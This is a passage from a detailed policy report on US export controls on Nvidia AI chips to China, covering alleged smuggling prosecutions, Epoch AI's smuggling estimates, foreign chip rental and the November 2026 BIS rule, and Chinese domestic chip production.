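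Sellers check large orders. One broker told a reporter that his $120 million order, for a Chinese maker of electrical appliances, was big enough to trigger an on-site inspection by Nvidia staff. The most serious American prosecution so far is largely about how the defendants allegedly got past such checks.

### The Supermicro case

Super Micro Computer (Supermicro) builds servers in San Jose, California. In March 2026 federal prosecutors in Manhattan charged three people with conspiring to divert its servers to China: Yih-Shyan Liaw, a co-founder who sat on the board; Ruei-Tsang Chang, a manager in the Taiwan office; and Ting-Wei Sun, a contractor whom prosecutors call a "fixer". The Department of Justice describes the allegations in *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology*.

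Liaw and Chang allegedly worked with brokers with customers in China. They told executives of a Southeast Asian company, which the indictment calls Company-1, what to order from Supermicro. Many of the servers were assembled in the United States and shipped to Company-1 through Supermicro's facilities in Taiwan. A logistics firm then repacked the servers in unmarked boxes and shipped them to China. Company-1 bought about $2.5 billion of servers this way in 2024 and 2025.

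The only explicit figure prosecutors give for China covers late April to mid-May 2025, when they allege at least $510 million of the servers went there. They also allege that Company-1 had nowhere to store or use the servers it was buying, and that most of them ended up in China. Epoch AI therefore assumes that between half and all of the $2.5 billion in servers reached China.

Supermicro's compliance staff noticed that Company-1's orders were growing, so they held back shipments and started audits. According to the allegations collected in *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026), Liaw and Chang then worked to get the holds lifted. Chang allegedly arranged for a "friendly" auditor and helped produce false leases, which made it look as if Company-1 had enough data-centre space for its purchases. The group allegedly had thousands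 of dummy servers, physical copies that did not work, and filled a warehouse with them for an audit in August 2025.

Some of the same dummies were used again in December 2025, when a Commerce Department officer came to inspect the servers. Surveillance cameras filmed Sun and a broker preparing for the visit. According to prosecutors, they used a hair dryer to move labels and serial numbers from one box to another.

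The allegations fit the trader's formula in that the buyer, Company-1, had little to lose. They fit it less well on the seller's side, because prosecutors say insiders at the large manufacturer ran the scheme. If so, the risk to the manufacturer's legal business did not restrain the people making the sales. Compliance staff could reasonably trust a board member who vouched for a customer.

On 8 October 2026 Sun pleaded guilty to four counts. The Indian Express' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* lists them as conspiracies to violate export controls, to smuggle goods out of the United States, to defraud the country and to obstruct justice. A judge will sentence him in September 2027, according to Constantin's (2026) *Super Micro case 'fixer' pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*. Liaw has pleaded not guilty, and Chang had not appeared in court when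 Sun entered his plea. The plea establishes Sun's own part in a conspiracy, but it does not prove the case against the other two men or settle how many of the servers reached China.

Supermicro is not a defendant. It said the alleged conduct broke its policies and that it was cooperating with investigators, according to AP's *3 men are charged with conspiring to smuggle US artificial intelligence* (2026). In August, it said its current senior leaders had not known about the scheme.

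### The Megaspeed case

Megaspeed International, a Singapore company that rents out Nvidia chips, is suspected of smuggling but has not been charged. The suspicion rests mainly on a gap between the number of chips it imported and the number Nvidia found at its sites. Thairath Online, citing Bloomberg's analysis of Malaysian and Indonesian customs data, reported that the company imported at least $4.6 billion worth of chips, or around 136,000, from 2023 to November 2025. Nvidia's inventory of the sites found the equivalent of some 86,000. That leaves about 50,000 unaccounted for, most of them probably from the Blackwell generation.

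Some or all of those 50,000 chips may have gone to China. But they could also have been in storage, on their way to a new building, or at a site that Nvidia did not visit, and Megaspeed could have sold some to a company allowed to own them. Epoch AI's estimate of how many reached China ranges from none to all 50,000, which seems fair.

*Singapore company allegedly helped China smuggle $2 billion worth of Nvidia AI* (Shilov), which summarises a New York Times investigation, reports that Megaspeed began in 2023 as the offshore unit of 7Road, a Chinese gaming and cloud company with state investors. Nvidia disputed the claimed ties to China. C4ADS (2026), a Washington non-profit that works from public records, traced the company's ownership and concluded only that the ultimate owners "may have ties" to China. Megaspeed also rented chips to Alibaba, which the rules then allowed as long as the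 chips stayed outside China, so the volume of its purchases is weak evidence of smuggling by itself.

In November 2026 the Department of Justice (2026) and the Commerce Department made a rare public comment on an open investigation, that of Megaspeed, to correct reports they considered inaccurate. The Legal 500's *The Megaspeed Investigation* (2026) recounts their timeline. Commerce opened the case in 2024 and asked Nvidia for its records of direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed in May 2025. In June 2025 BIS agents and Singaporean officers inspected the company's site and interviewed its chief executive. Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list the same month. The Justice Department then took over a criminal investigation, and the joint statement announced no charges.

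Singapore's own investigation concerns whether Megaspeed broke any Singaporean laws, Prime Minister Lawrence Wong said, according to The News International's *Singapore doubles down on Megaspeed investigation*. Officers had taken in a former executive for questioning and released her because they found no basis for prosecution. Breaking an American export rule is not automatically a crime in Singapore, so the two investigations could reach different results on the same facts. In a 2025 case over servers worth $390 million, Singapore charged three men with fraud.

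Megaspeed said its business is lawful and complies with American export controls, according to The Business Times' *US blacklists Megaspeed chip firm linked to Nvidia scandal*. It also hired an American law firm to review its compliance and count all its chips, The Straits Times' *Megaspeed on US blacklist* reported. On 23 November 2026, after a public argument in Washington over the delay, BIS put Megaspeed and six related firms on the Entity List. A listing requires a finding by officials but not proof in court.

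A complete count would be better evidence of whether chips were diverted than the listing is. If the law firm finds nearly 136,000 chips in Southeast Asia, the main evidence for diversion disappears.

### Other prosecutions

The clearest proven case is much smaller. Hao Global, a Houston company, and its owner pleaded guilty to smuggling, and investigators seized more than $50 million in Nvidia products and cash during the wider operation, according to the Department of Justice's *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network*. Epoch AI counts 1,776 H100s in that case, and the plea deal indicates that they reached China.

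Prosecutors brought more cases in the second half of 2026. On 24 August, prosecutors in Keelung, Taiwan, charged nine people, including Supermicro employees, in connection with 130 servers containing Nvidia's B300 chips. China Economic Review's *Nvidia employees charged with smuggling chips to China* (2026) reports that the prosecutors described a senior Nvidia manager in Taiwan as the "central figure", and that this was the first known indictment of an Nvidia employee for illegal exports. On 1 October, American agents arrested the owner of Earthmade Computer, a Californian server business. He allegedly used false end-user paperwork to send more than $300 million of servers to China through Malaysia and Singapore, according to Rajaraman, Ladd and colleagues (2026), in *5G CATS*.

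By mid-November, American prosecutors had charged 17 people in six investigations. Rajaraman and colleagues, engineers who propose a way to track chips, note that in the cases they looked at, investigators pieced the diversion together from shipping and payment records months or years later. By then, most of the chips had presumably been running in China for a long time. In the trader's formula, such investigations raise the chance of later punishment (*p*) but do little to raise the chance of interception (*q*).

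### Epoch AI's estimate

Every chip smuggled into China has to leave the legal supply chain and reach a customer there. Epoch AI therefore estimates total smuggling in two ways, from diversions and from resales, and combines the results.

For the diversion side, it adds up all the chips that prosecutors or reporters had described as diverted or missing by the end of 2025. The total is about 157,000 chips, or about 282,000 H100-equivalents because many are Blackwells. Supermicro accounts for 141,000 of the H100-equivalents if everything it sold to Company-1 reached China, and Megaspeed for 111,000 if all its missing chips did. These two cases make up nearly 90% of the total, and neither quantity has been proven.

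Epoch AI then corrects for false or exaggerated allegations, using a median accuracy of 80%, and for smuggling that nobody has detected. In simplified form:

$$\text{smuggled} = \frac{\text{alleged} \times \text{accuracy}}{\text{detection rate}}$$

The estimate depends mostly on the detection rate. If 80% of the 282,000 H100-equivalents alleged to have been smuggled really were, a detection rate of 80% gives a total of 282,000, and a rate of 10% gives about 2.3 million. Epoch AI says it can't confidently choose between rates like these from the evidence. It uses a median of about 25%, partly because that is the detection rate for tax evasion (the rate for corporate fraud is 33%). Its main text gives a range of 10 to 80%, but a note gives 10 to 60%. The medians are almost the same, so the choice of range mainly affects the low end of the estimate.

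At 25% the formula gives about 900,000, but Epoch AI's median for the diversion side is 530,000. Most of the difference arises because the full model uses ranges for the two big cases, from half to all of the alleged amount for Supermicro and from zero to 50,000 chips for Megaspeed. Using the midpoints lowers the total from the alleged 282,000 to about 191,000, and the formula then gives about 610,000. The shapes of the distributions and doubts about the smaller cases presumably explain the rest.

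| Detection rate | Allegations at face value, times 0.8 | Two big cases at mid-range, times 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 282,000 | 191,000 |
| 60% | 376,000 | 255,000 |
| 25% | 902,000 | 612,000 |
| 10% | 2,256,000 | 1,530,000 |

The range in the right-hand column is close to Epoch AI's 90% interval for diversion, 180,000 to 1.6 million. So that interval is wide mostly because the detection rate is poorly known.

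In the mid-range version, a 25% detection rate implies that about 460,000 smuggled H100-equivalents have gone unnoticed, more than three times the size of the whole alleged Supermicro operation. That may be plausible, because the Supermicro scheme had been running for more than two years when prosecutors made it public. The new cases since Epoch AI published its estimate in April 2026 are small by comparison. Earthmade and the Taiwanese case together add roughly 20,000 H100-equivalents, assuming the same ratio of money to computing power as in the Supermicro case. This is weak evidence that the detection rate is above 25%, because investigations take so long that another large scheme from 2025 could easily surface in 2027.

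Epoch AI's resale-side estimate multiplies the number of vendors in China by the number of chips each sells in a year, then scales up for smuggled chips that never pass through a vendor. For 2024 it assumes 38 to 150 vendors, each selling between about 200 and 12,000 chips. The geometric midpoints of these ranges are around 75 vendors and 1,600 chips, which gives 120,000 chips. Epoch AI thinks about 82% of smuggled chips go through such vendors, so the total is about 146,000. Its full calculation gives a higher total because a few very large vendors raise the average. Over both years, the resale-side estimate has a median of 700,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90% interval of 230,000 to 2.3 million.

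The blend gives more weight to the diversion side, which is better documented. Its median is 660,000, with an interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median is closer to 700,000 than to 530,000 despite those weights because Epoch AI averages random draws from the two sides, and both distributions have a long upper tail. Suppose each side is equally likely to give 1, 2 or 6. Both medians are 2, but the median of their average is 3.5, since a single 6 raises the average to at least 3.5. Averaging also narrows the interval, because the chances of getting the lowest and highest values each fall from a third to a ninth. Part of the 660,000 therefore comes from the method and doesn't indicate extra smuggling, though this effect is small compared with the width of the interval.

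By the median estimate, smuggled chips made up about a third of China's AI computing power at the end of 2025 and 3% of the world's. By the upper estimate, they made up most of China's.

### Other estimates and the trade records

Two earlier estimates are lower but overlap with Epoch AI's. CNAS modelled two routes for 2024, one in which shell companies bought small batches from resellers, and one in which real cloud companies acted as fronts, bought in bulk and sent part of it on to China. It arrived at a median of about 140,000 chips, with a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. Aqib Zakaria of ChinaTalk, a publication on Chinese technology policy, took the CNAS figure as a starting point and projected it to 2025. Epoch AI converts all of them to the same units:

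| Median, in H100-equivalents (90% interval) | CNAS and ChinaTalk | Epoch AI |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 103,000 (13,000 to 599,000) | 159,000 (64,000 to 419,000) |
| 2025 | 312,000 (176,000 to 565,000) | 480,000 (189,000 to 1.3 million) |
| Total | 452,000 (194,000 to 1.3 million) | 663,000 (294,000 to 1.6 million) |

Much of the disagreement is about which chips smugglers moved. Epoch AI's 2024 estimate of 169,000 chips is about a quarter higher than the other estimate of 136,000, but it is more than half higher in computing power. Epoch AI assumed that smugglers moved more H100s and H200s and fewer A100s in 2024, and more Blackwells in 2025.

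The estimates share inputs, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if they were independent. ChinaTalk's estimate builds on the CNAS one, and the resale side of Epoch AI's estimate uses the CNAS ranges for vendors and volumes. CNAS also found 132 listings for controlled chips on three Chinese marketplaces, and the stock sellers claimed implied around 100,000 H100s in December 2024. CNAS describes these data as patchy and probably unreliable, and sellers have a reason to exaggerate their stock.

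Customs records are a more independent source. For 2024 and 2025, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* lists this September 2026 finding as consistent with about $3 billion of smuggled chips. The gap would make sense if shippers lie to Malaysian customs but have little reason to lie to Chinese customs. At the Supermicro ratio, the $3.2 billion gap would mean about 180,000 H100-equivalents went through Malaysia alone, more than a quarter of Epoch AI's median.

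Such gaps can also have innocent causes. An importing country usually records where goods were made and an exporting country where they are going next, so a Malaysian server that passes through Singapore can appear as an import from Malaysia in Chinese data and as an export to Singapore in Malaysian data. Some servers also contain no restricted chips. The gap supports the view that smuggling runs to billions of dollars, but it doesn't measure the amount smuggled.

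Documented individual shipments add up to much less. C4ADS found 50 exports of restricted Nvidia chips through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and China from 2023 to 2025, worth $13.4 million, less than half a percent of the Malaysian gap. It also found that Chinese universities and research institutes bought at least 56 restricted chips between July 2025 and January 2026 as part of much larger contracts. C4ADS counted only chips that the documents mention by name, so it expects the real volume to be far higher.

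### Smuggling during the H20 ban

In April 2025 the Commerce Department began requiring licences for Nvidia's cut-down H20, and reversed course in July. In those three months smugglers brought more than $1 billion of AI chips into China, according to a Financial Times investigation that Epoch AI relies on. One reseller, Gate of the Era, reportedly sold almost $400 million of them. The $510 million of Supermicro servers allegedly went to China in the same period, so the $1 billion figure may include some of them.

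Epoch AI converts the $1 billion to about 24,000 chips, or 44,000 H100-equivalents. For comparison, China had legally imported H20s worth about 220,000 H100-equivalents between their introduction in 2024 and the ban. If those imports took about a year, they came to 55,000 a quarter. So the reported smuggling during the ban was equal to about four fifths of the lost supply in raw arithmetic. (It replaced less of the H20's usefulness for inference.)

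Some of that smuggling would have happened without the ban. Epoch AI estimates that about 52,000 H100-equivalents were smuggled in the last quarter of 2024, before the ban, which is more than the Financial Times found during it. The two figures are not comparable, because only Epoch AI's includes undetected smuggling, but the Financial Times' $1 billion is not enough on its own to show that smuggling rose. Epoch AI's model cannot show a rise either, because it assumes larger vendors during the ban months to allow for operations like Gate of the Era.

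The increase is easier to believe over the whole of 2025. Epoch AI's median estimate rises from 169,000 smuggled chips in 2024 to 280,000 in 2025, and because the newer chips are much faster, the smuggled computing power tripled. The H20 ban probably contributed by removing the best legal option, which would have raised the price smugglers could charge. But the Blackwell B200, the chip black-market buyers wanted most, was becoming available at the same time, and they would have wanted it even if they could buy H20s. When the ban ended, black-market demand seemed to fall at first. China then restricted H20 imports itself, and Epoch AI does not know whether smuggling recovered.

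### What smuggling does to exclusion

To estimate exclusion, we have to guess how much Chinese buyers would have bought without controls. If they would have bought 3 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, roughly a seventh of the world's stock, Epoch AI's median estimate implies an exclusion of 78%, with an interval of 47% to 90%.

The controls did better than this if Chinese demand was higher. But smuggled computing power seems to have grown faster than legal and domestic supply could replace it. Prosecutions may slow the smuggling. Epoch AI suggests that breaking up several large operations could already have reduced it, though it has no figures for 2026.

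These estimates count only chips that physically entered China, so they would exclude the same chips if a Chinese company rented them in Malaysia.

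## Renting restricted chips in foreign data centres

A Chinese company can use Nvidia chips without bringing them into China. Its engineers send their code and data to a data centre in Malaysia or Japan, train a model there, and download the weights. The chips stay with the operator that legally imported them. This remote access appeared to be lawful until November 2026, and it may have given Chinese companies more computing power than smuggling has.

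### Why a control on shipping missed remote use

In January 2009 BIS concluded that a company selling computing time over a network exports nothing, because it "is not shipping or transmitting any commodity, software, or technology to the user" (quoted by WilmerHale). BIS repeated this view in 2014, according to Legal 500's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule On Remote Access To Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), and reasoned similarly about software. A foreigner could run a program on an American server as long as they couldn't download it or obtain controlled technology.

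Exempting rented chips from export controls makes sense for most cloud computing. A customer who logs in to a server learns nothing about how to make its chips and loses the use of them when the lease ends. The exemption makes less sense for AI, because the customer keeps the trained model.

BIS could have addressed this in October 2023, when it extended its licence requirement to Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries. But the rule covered chips exported "for an entity" of that kind and, according to the National Law Review, did not expressly mention computing power sold as a service. A Chinese company's Singapore subsidiary needed a licence to buy an H100, but apparently not to rent one from a nearby data centre.

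When the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, exporters became unsure whether even the ban on sales to subsidiaries still applied. BIS confirmed a year later that it did, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau* (2026). In the same guidance, BIS (2026) told "bona fide" data-centre operators that, "until further notice", they did not have to stop using chips they already had.

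The House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act on 12 January 2026. The bill would give BIS authority over foreigners' use of controlled items through the internet or cloud services, according to Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs*. The Senate had not passed it when BIS issued its own rule in November.

### How much computing power Chinese companies rent

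In the best-known deal, the Chinese internet company Tencent reportedly arranged to use about 15,000 Nvidia B200 chips in Japan for $1.2 billion, or $80,000 a chip. The chips that Megaspeed imported cost about $34,000 each on average, according to the customs data in the previous section. B200s probably cost more, but the deal still seems to be worth roughly twice as much as the hardware. The difference has to cover electricity, buildings, finance and the operator's profit.

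Megaspeed supplies computing power to Chinese companies from data centres in several places, including Malaysia, according to the Associated Press's *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026).

Estimates of the total start at about 670,000 H100-equivalents. ChinaTalk, which also produced one of the smuggling estimates, got about 1 million from a simulation that repeated the calculation many times, each time drawing the uncertain quantities from ranges the analyst found plausible. The result depends heavily on those ranges, which are hard to set because data centre operators have little reason to disclose their tenants.

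These totals can be roughly checked against the operator Megaspeed. Nvidia found some 86,000 chips at Megaspeed's sites, which would be 86,000 H100-equivalents if all were H100s and about 194,000 if all were B200s. Reaching the low estimate would then take four to eight operators of that size, each renting every chip to Chinese customers. That is a lot of large operators, but it seems possible, since four Southeast Asian countries are among the top ten importers of AI chips.

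Counting rented chips lowers exclusion considerably. The table adds the two rental estimates to Epoch AI's median estimate of smuggling, assuming that all three are for roughly the end of 2025. It shows exclusion under two guesses at what Chinese companies would have acquired without controls.

| Computing power obtained despite the controls | Total, in H100-equivalents | Exclusion if demand was 3 million | Exclusion if demand was 5 million |
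|---|---|---|---|
| Smuggled only | 660,000 | 78% | 87% |
| Smuggled, plus low rental estimate | 1.33 million | 56% | 73% |
| Smuggled, plus ChinaTalk's rental estimate | 1.66 million | 45% | 67% |

These figures probably overstate the loss. Chinese companies have customers in Southeast Asia and elsewhere, and would have rented some computing power near them even if they could have bought any chip. Some chips may also be counted twice, since those missing from Megaspeed's sites could be in China or running for a Chinese tenant somewhere Nvidia did not look.

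### What the November 2026 rule requires

The Bureau of Industry and Security released its rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), on 16 November 2026, and it took effect three days later. The rule added § 744.24 to the export regulations. Under this section, a supplier needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre if the supplier knows that the data centre will provide "a significant volume of computing power" to a company based in Macau or a D:5 country, or to one whose ultimate parent is based there. The rule covers servers as well as the chips inside them, and it applies wherever the data centre is.

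A volume becomes significant above 12 million TPP, or 750 H100s. Nvidia rates the B200 at about 2,250 trillion 16-bit operations a second without sparsity, which makes its TPP 36,000. Tencent's cluster therefore comes to

$$15{,}000 \times 36{,}000 = 540 \text{ million TPP}$$

This is 45 times the threshold. An operator buying B200s in eight-chip servers could rent up to 41 servers to a Chinese company without a licence.

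The limit is also far stricter than Nvidia's earlier one. According to Tom's Hardware's *New US rules aim to close loophole, restrict Chinese firms’ remote access*, Nvidia told operators in November that 51% of their business had to come from non-Chinese companies. Under Nvidia's limit, an operator with 86,000 H100s could have rented 42,000 of them to Chinese customers, 56 times what BIS now allows without a licence.

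Operators cannot avoid the threshold by splitting a cluster between buildings, because it applies to both single data centres and "linked data centers", which Morrison Foerster describes as facilities networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. The firm suggests that operators with several sites consider separating the computing power they rent to Chinese customers from the rest.

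The rule also covers indirect access through an intermediary. According to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026), it applies to customers that train or provide models for restricted companies. A start-up in Singapore with no Chinese owners can therefore trigger the licence requirement if it rents 1,000 H100s to train a model for a company in Shenzhen.

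Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) explains that "knowledge" here, as elsewhere in the export regulations, includes awareness that something is highly probable. Suppliers have to ask a foreign data centre whether any of its customers are restricted companies, and BIS expects them to keep records of the checks. If the data centre can't or won't answer, the supplier must treat this as a warning sign. BIS then presumes that the supplier knows about a prohibited use unless the supplier resolves the doubt.

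Two further provisions close routes that exporters have used under other controls. Export rules often exempt foreign products with only a small share of American content, but that exemption does not apply when the party moving the product knows of a prohibited use. The exceptions that let companies ship without a licence elsewhere do not apply either, unless BIS provides otherwise.

If a data centre takes on a large Chinese tenant after the chips are delivered, its owner or operator needs a licence, even if that company had no part in the original export. A supplier that ships without a licence must warn the recipient of this requirement.

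Data centres that were already providing this much computing power to restricted companies have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. Those that carry on without one "face future export restrictions".

BIS made an exception for commercial recommender systems, the software that chooses which videos or products to show a user, because it does not think they pose the same threat. The exception requires the customer to use the computing power only for this purpose, and it requires a filing with BIS (National Law Review, 2026). It will matter to Chinese social media and shopping companies with users abroad. But the chips that rank videos can also train language models, and the company renting them out cannot easily tell which use the customer is making of them.

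### Five more licensed countries, and tighter terms for foundries

The rule also requires a licence for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whoever the data centre's customers are. BIS judged that these countries present "a higher-than-normal risk of diversion". This requirement targets smuggling at least as much as renting, since sellers must now get permission before shipping servers to Malaysian warehouses like those in many indictments. In reviewing applications, BIS will consider the effect on national security, how well the country's own export controls work, and how far it cooperates with BIS on enforcement.

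Companies based in the United States, or with an ultimate parent there, don't need this licence. Sellers must instead send BIS a monthly report on the chips delivered to them, including the product, quantity, TPP, destination and end users. American cloud companies can keep building in Malaysia with little delay while their local competitors wait for licences. American companies still need a licence under § 744.24 to rent more than 12 million TPP to a Chinese company.

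BIS also warned that it will watch for countries that tolerate evasion of the rule, and it listed import restrictions, further licence requirements, a move to a less favourable country group and Entity List designations among the possible consequences. These threats are meant to raise *r*, the chance in the third-country government's calculation that the controlling state will act.

The remaining changes concern foundries. A Chinese company that can neither buy nor rent Nvidia chips could set up a design firm in Malaysia and have a foundry in Taiwan make chips for it. A presumption introduced in 2025 that such chips are controlled makes this harder, but foundries had several ways to overcome it. The new rule removes two of them when the designer or its ultimate parent is in a D:1, D:4 or D:5 country, or in one of the five newly licensed countries. In those cases, BIS must generally have approved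 or authorised the designer.

BIS also now applies a worldwide licence requirement to controlled data-centre chips that foundries and packaging companies make for any designer without "authorized" status. Holland & Knight point out that designers from outside Country Groups A:1 and A:5 and Taiwan cannot qualify for that status. This excludes Israeli firms unless BIS has already approved them, although Israel is not a commonly suspected route to China.

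### Weak points in the rule

BIS has a presumption of denial for advanced chips sold directly to Chinese companies, but it will review applications to serve them from abroad "on a case-by-case basis". Legal 500's *'AI Diffusion' 2.0* (2026) takes this to mean that BIS will be open to granting licences, but notes that BIS has not said which factors it will consider, as it has for the five countries. An administration could therefore refuse or approve nearly every application without changing the rule. This makes licences easy to trade in negotiations with Beijing, and makes it hard for operators to know whether a data centre planned to run for ten years will have tenants.

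Checking customers depends on finding out who owns them, and even C4ADS could not establish conclusively who owns Megaspeed. A data centre's sales staff will rarely do better, and they have an incentive to accept the customer.

It is also unclear what suppliers should look for. They are supposed to ask about direct and indirect ownership or control by persons in D:5 countries, but the licence requirement, as BIS summarises it, depends on where the company or its ultimate parent has its headquarters. A Singapore company owned by two businessmen in Shanghai has no Chinese parent company. Jones Day counts such a company as restricted, while other law firms mention only headquarters and parents. BIS could clarify this after the comment period ends on 19 January 2027.

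A Chinese company can still rent up to 750 H100s without a licence. This probably matters little for training leading models, since a run that takes three months on Tencent's cluster would take about 11 years on 750 H100s. A company could match Tencent's cluster by renting from 45 separate operators, but training one model across them would mean connecting their sites and sharing the work, which would make them linked data centres. An operator might not know about the link if its tenant had also rented from a competitor in another country.

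Using finished models is different, because each request can go to a different site. Dozens of unconnected clusters below the threshold would serve a chatbot's users quite well. The way the threshold is set also favours this use. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), citing TechCrunch, puts it at 750 chips whether they are H100s or H200s, even though the H200 is better at inference.

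BIS has also left some doubt about whose use counts towards the 12 million. Its summary refers both to computing power for "an entity" and to "companies". If the limit applies to each customer separately, one operator could rent 700 H100s to each of ten unrelated Chinese companies, but the second lease would break a limit on their combined use. Lawyers' summaries differ in the same way.

US export law can treat a change in how a company uses a chip abroad as a transfer that needs a licence. But an operator that already has its chips and keeps the Chinese tenant it had before November hasn't changed how it uses them. BIS deals with such operators through the 90-day deadline, and the only penalty it names there is losing future exports. That is a serious threat to a company that plans to buy each new generation of chips, but a company that built one data centre for one Chinese tenant may be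 happy to collect rent until the chips wear out. According to Legal 500, BIS also hasn't explained what happens to an operator that applies in time but gets no licence within the 90 days.

BIS has a stronger argument against these operators. It maintains that exporting chips to a third country to provide computing power to a Chinese company has been illegal since 2023, because those chips were "for an entity" in China all along. If so, suppliers and operators could be punished for old leases, whatever they buy next. Morrison Foerster call BIS's claims about past deployments "contestable", and the National Law Review mocks them at length. The claims are hard to reconcile with the 2009 opinion and with the May 2026 guidance that told operators they could continue, although BIS can answer that the guidance protected only those who were otherwise following the rules.

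The rule's legal basis is also open to challenge. BIS had advocated for the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it thought it needed new legislation to control remote access, according to WilmerHale. A data-centre company that sues could cite that advocacy against the agency. A court might still uphold the rule, because it formally requires a licence for moving or repurposing a chip, not for selling a service.

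That choice of legal form leaves a gap in the United States. The rule applies to exports, re-exports and transfers within a foreign country, and an American chipmaker's sale to a data centre in Virginia is none of these. So BIS apparently cannot use § 744.24 to control a Chinese company's rental of chips located in the United States. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* explains that the bill would close at least part of this gap.

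### Whether to let Chinese companies rent at all

Supporters of the rule think renting had made the controls easy to avoid. John Moolenaar, the Republican who chairs the House committee on competition with China, said in the Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026) that China had been exploiting such loopholes "for years". The Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank in California, calls remote access "a path of least resistance" for restricted companies. A company that rents chips does not need dummy servers or false labels, and does not risk losing a shipment.

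The argument for letting Chinese companies rent restricted chips abroad is that their access can be cut off. A smuggled server in Shenzhen will run until it breaks, and American officials can't do anything about it. If the same server is in Osaka, the operator can end the lease, and a government can tell it to. Operators can also see roughly how much computing power each tenant uses. While Chinese companies are tenants, their money goes to data centres that buy American chips, and their engineers keep writing software for those chips. American Action Forum's *AI Export Controls* adds that legislation restricting remote access would probably hold back AI development in the United States.

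The power to cut off a tenant is worth less than it sounds, because training is fast. If Tencent's cluster ran at 40% of its rated speed, a common sort of figure for large training runs, then in 90 days it would perform

$$15{,}000 \times (2.25 \times 10^{15}) \times 0.4 \times (7.8 \times 10^{6}) \approx 10^{26}$$

operations. This is the amount of training at which the AI Diffusion Rule would have begun to control a model's weights. So the notice period that BIS gave existing operators is long enough for a tenant to finish a run of that size and take the result home. The November rule also removed the control on weights, which BIS had never enforced, so once the tenant has downloaded the model BIS has little hold on it.

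Cutting off access to rented chips does more damage to inference than to training, because a company that serves millions of users from those chips needs them every day and must replace them when the lease ends. Threatening to end leases may therefore give Washington some leverage over Chinese companies' businesses abroad, even though it cannot undo training they have already done.

Whether renting harms the controlling state also depends on what the tenants would do without it. If they would otherwise go without chips, every lease weakens the controls. But some would buy smuggled chips instead. The National Law Review suggests there was little reason to smuggle while renting seemed to be legal. Many smuggled anyway, because some Chinese buyers want machines that no foreign landlord can switch off. A ban on renting should still push up the price of smuggled chips, and with it the interception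 rate needed to make smuggling unprofitable. If a quarter of the demand for the 670,000 rented H100-equivalents shifted to smuggled chips, that would add about 168,000, slightly more than Epoch AI's median estimate of 159,000 smuggled in 2024 alone.

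## Replacing American chips

A Chinese company that can neither buy nor rent American chips can use Chinese ones. These chips narrow the gap in computing power, and neither American prosecutors nor foreign data center owners can cut off their supply. By the end of 2025, Chinese designers had supplied chips equivalent to about 904,000 Nvidia H100s, according to ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*. Some of those chips contained foreign silicon and memory, though, and in late 2026 China still couldn't make enough memory of its own.

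### Weaker chips in larger numbers

Huawei's Ascend line accounts for about 700,000 of the 904,000 H100 equivalents. ChinaTalk counts about 650,000 Ascend 910Cs, each about three quarters as fast as an H100, and 600,000 older 910Bs, each about a third as fast. Nine smaller designers supplied the rest. The largest, Alibaba's T-Head, had sold 470,000 chips that together match 70,500 H100s.

Feith (2026) told the Senate Banking Committee that Huawei's newest chip, the Ascend 950PR, still trails the H100, which Nvidia released in 2022. He estimated that Nvidia's best chips are five to eight times as powerful as Huawei's best and said the ratio could reach 17 by 2027.

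Huawei compensates for weaker chips by wiring more of them together into a single machine. The Indian Express' *China's Huawei sets 2027 launch for new AI chips* reports that it has shipped more than 1,000 of these systems to over 370 customers. A letter from the House Select Committee on China (2025) quotes press reports that White House officials concluded that one of them, the CloudMatrix 384, performed as well as Nvidia's NVL72, though it contains 384 chips to the NVL72's 72. This approach only works at scale if China can make several times as many chips as it would need of Nvidia's, with memory for each.

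### Factories and foreign parts

Semiconductor Manufacturing International Corporation (SMIC), in Shanghai, is the only Chinese foundry able to mass-produce logic chips at 7 nanometres, according to The Standard's *Chinese chipmaker SMIC increases prices on strong AI demand* (2026). In *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity*, Liang and Li (2026) treat SMIC's 7-nanometre capacity as a more immediate limit on Chinese AI chipmakers than chip design. SMIC is also slower than TSMC. Tom's Hardware cites a JP Morgan estimate that an Ascend takes about eight months from blank wafer to finished processor, against about three months for similar chips at TSMC.

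SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, thinks SMIC has spare capacity. It estimated that SMIC could process 45,000 wafers a month at 7 nanometres and below at the end of 2025, rising to 60,000 in 2026, and calculated that this could yield tens of millions of Ascend dies a year if SMIC made nothing else. Some chip designers could still be short of capacity, because SMIC also makes other products and probably treats Huawei better than smaller designers. Cambricon, for example, is aiming for 500,000 AI chips in 2026, and Tom's Hardware notes that SMIC would have to take capacity away from other important customers to make them.

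Ball (2025), of the Foundation for American Innovation, told Congress that China needs immersion lithography machines from the Dutch company ASML for every AI chip Huawei makes. These machines are less advanced than ASML's extreme-ultraviolet ones, and the Dutch government lets some Chinese firms buy certain models to make older types of chip. Ball said the buyers stockpile the machines or divert them to more advanced production.

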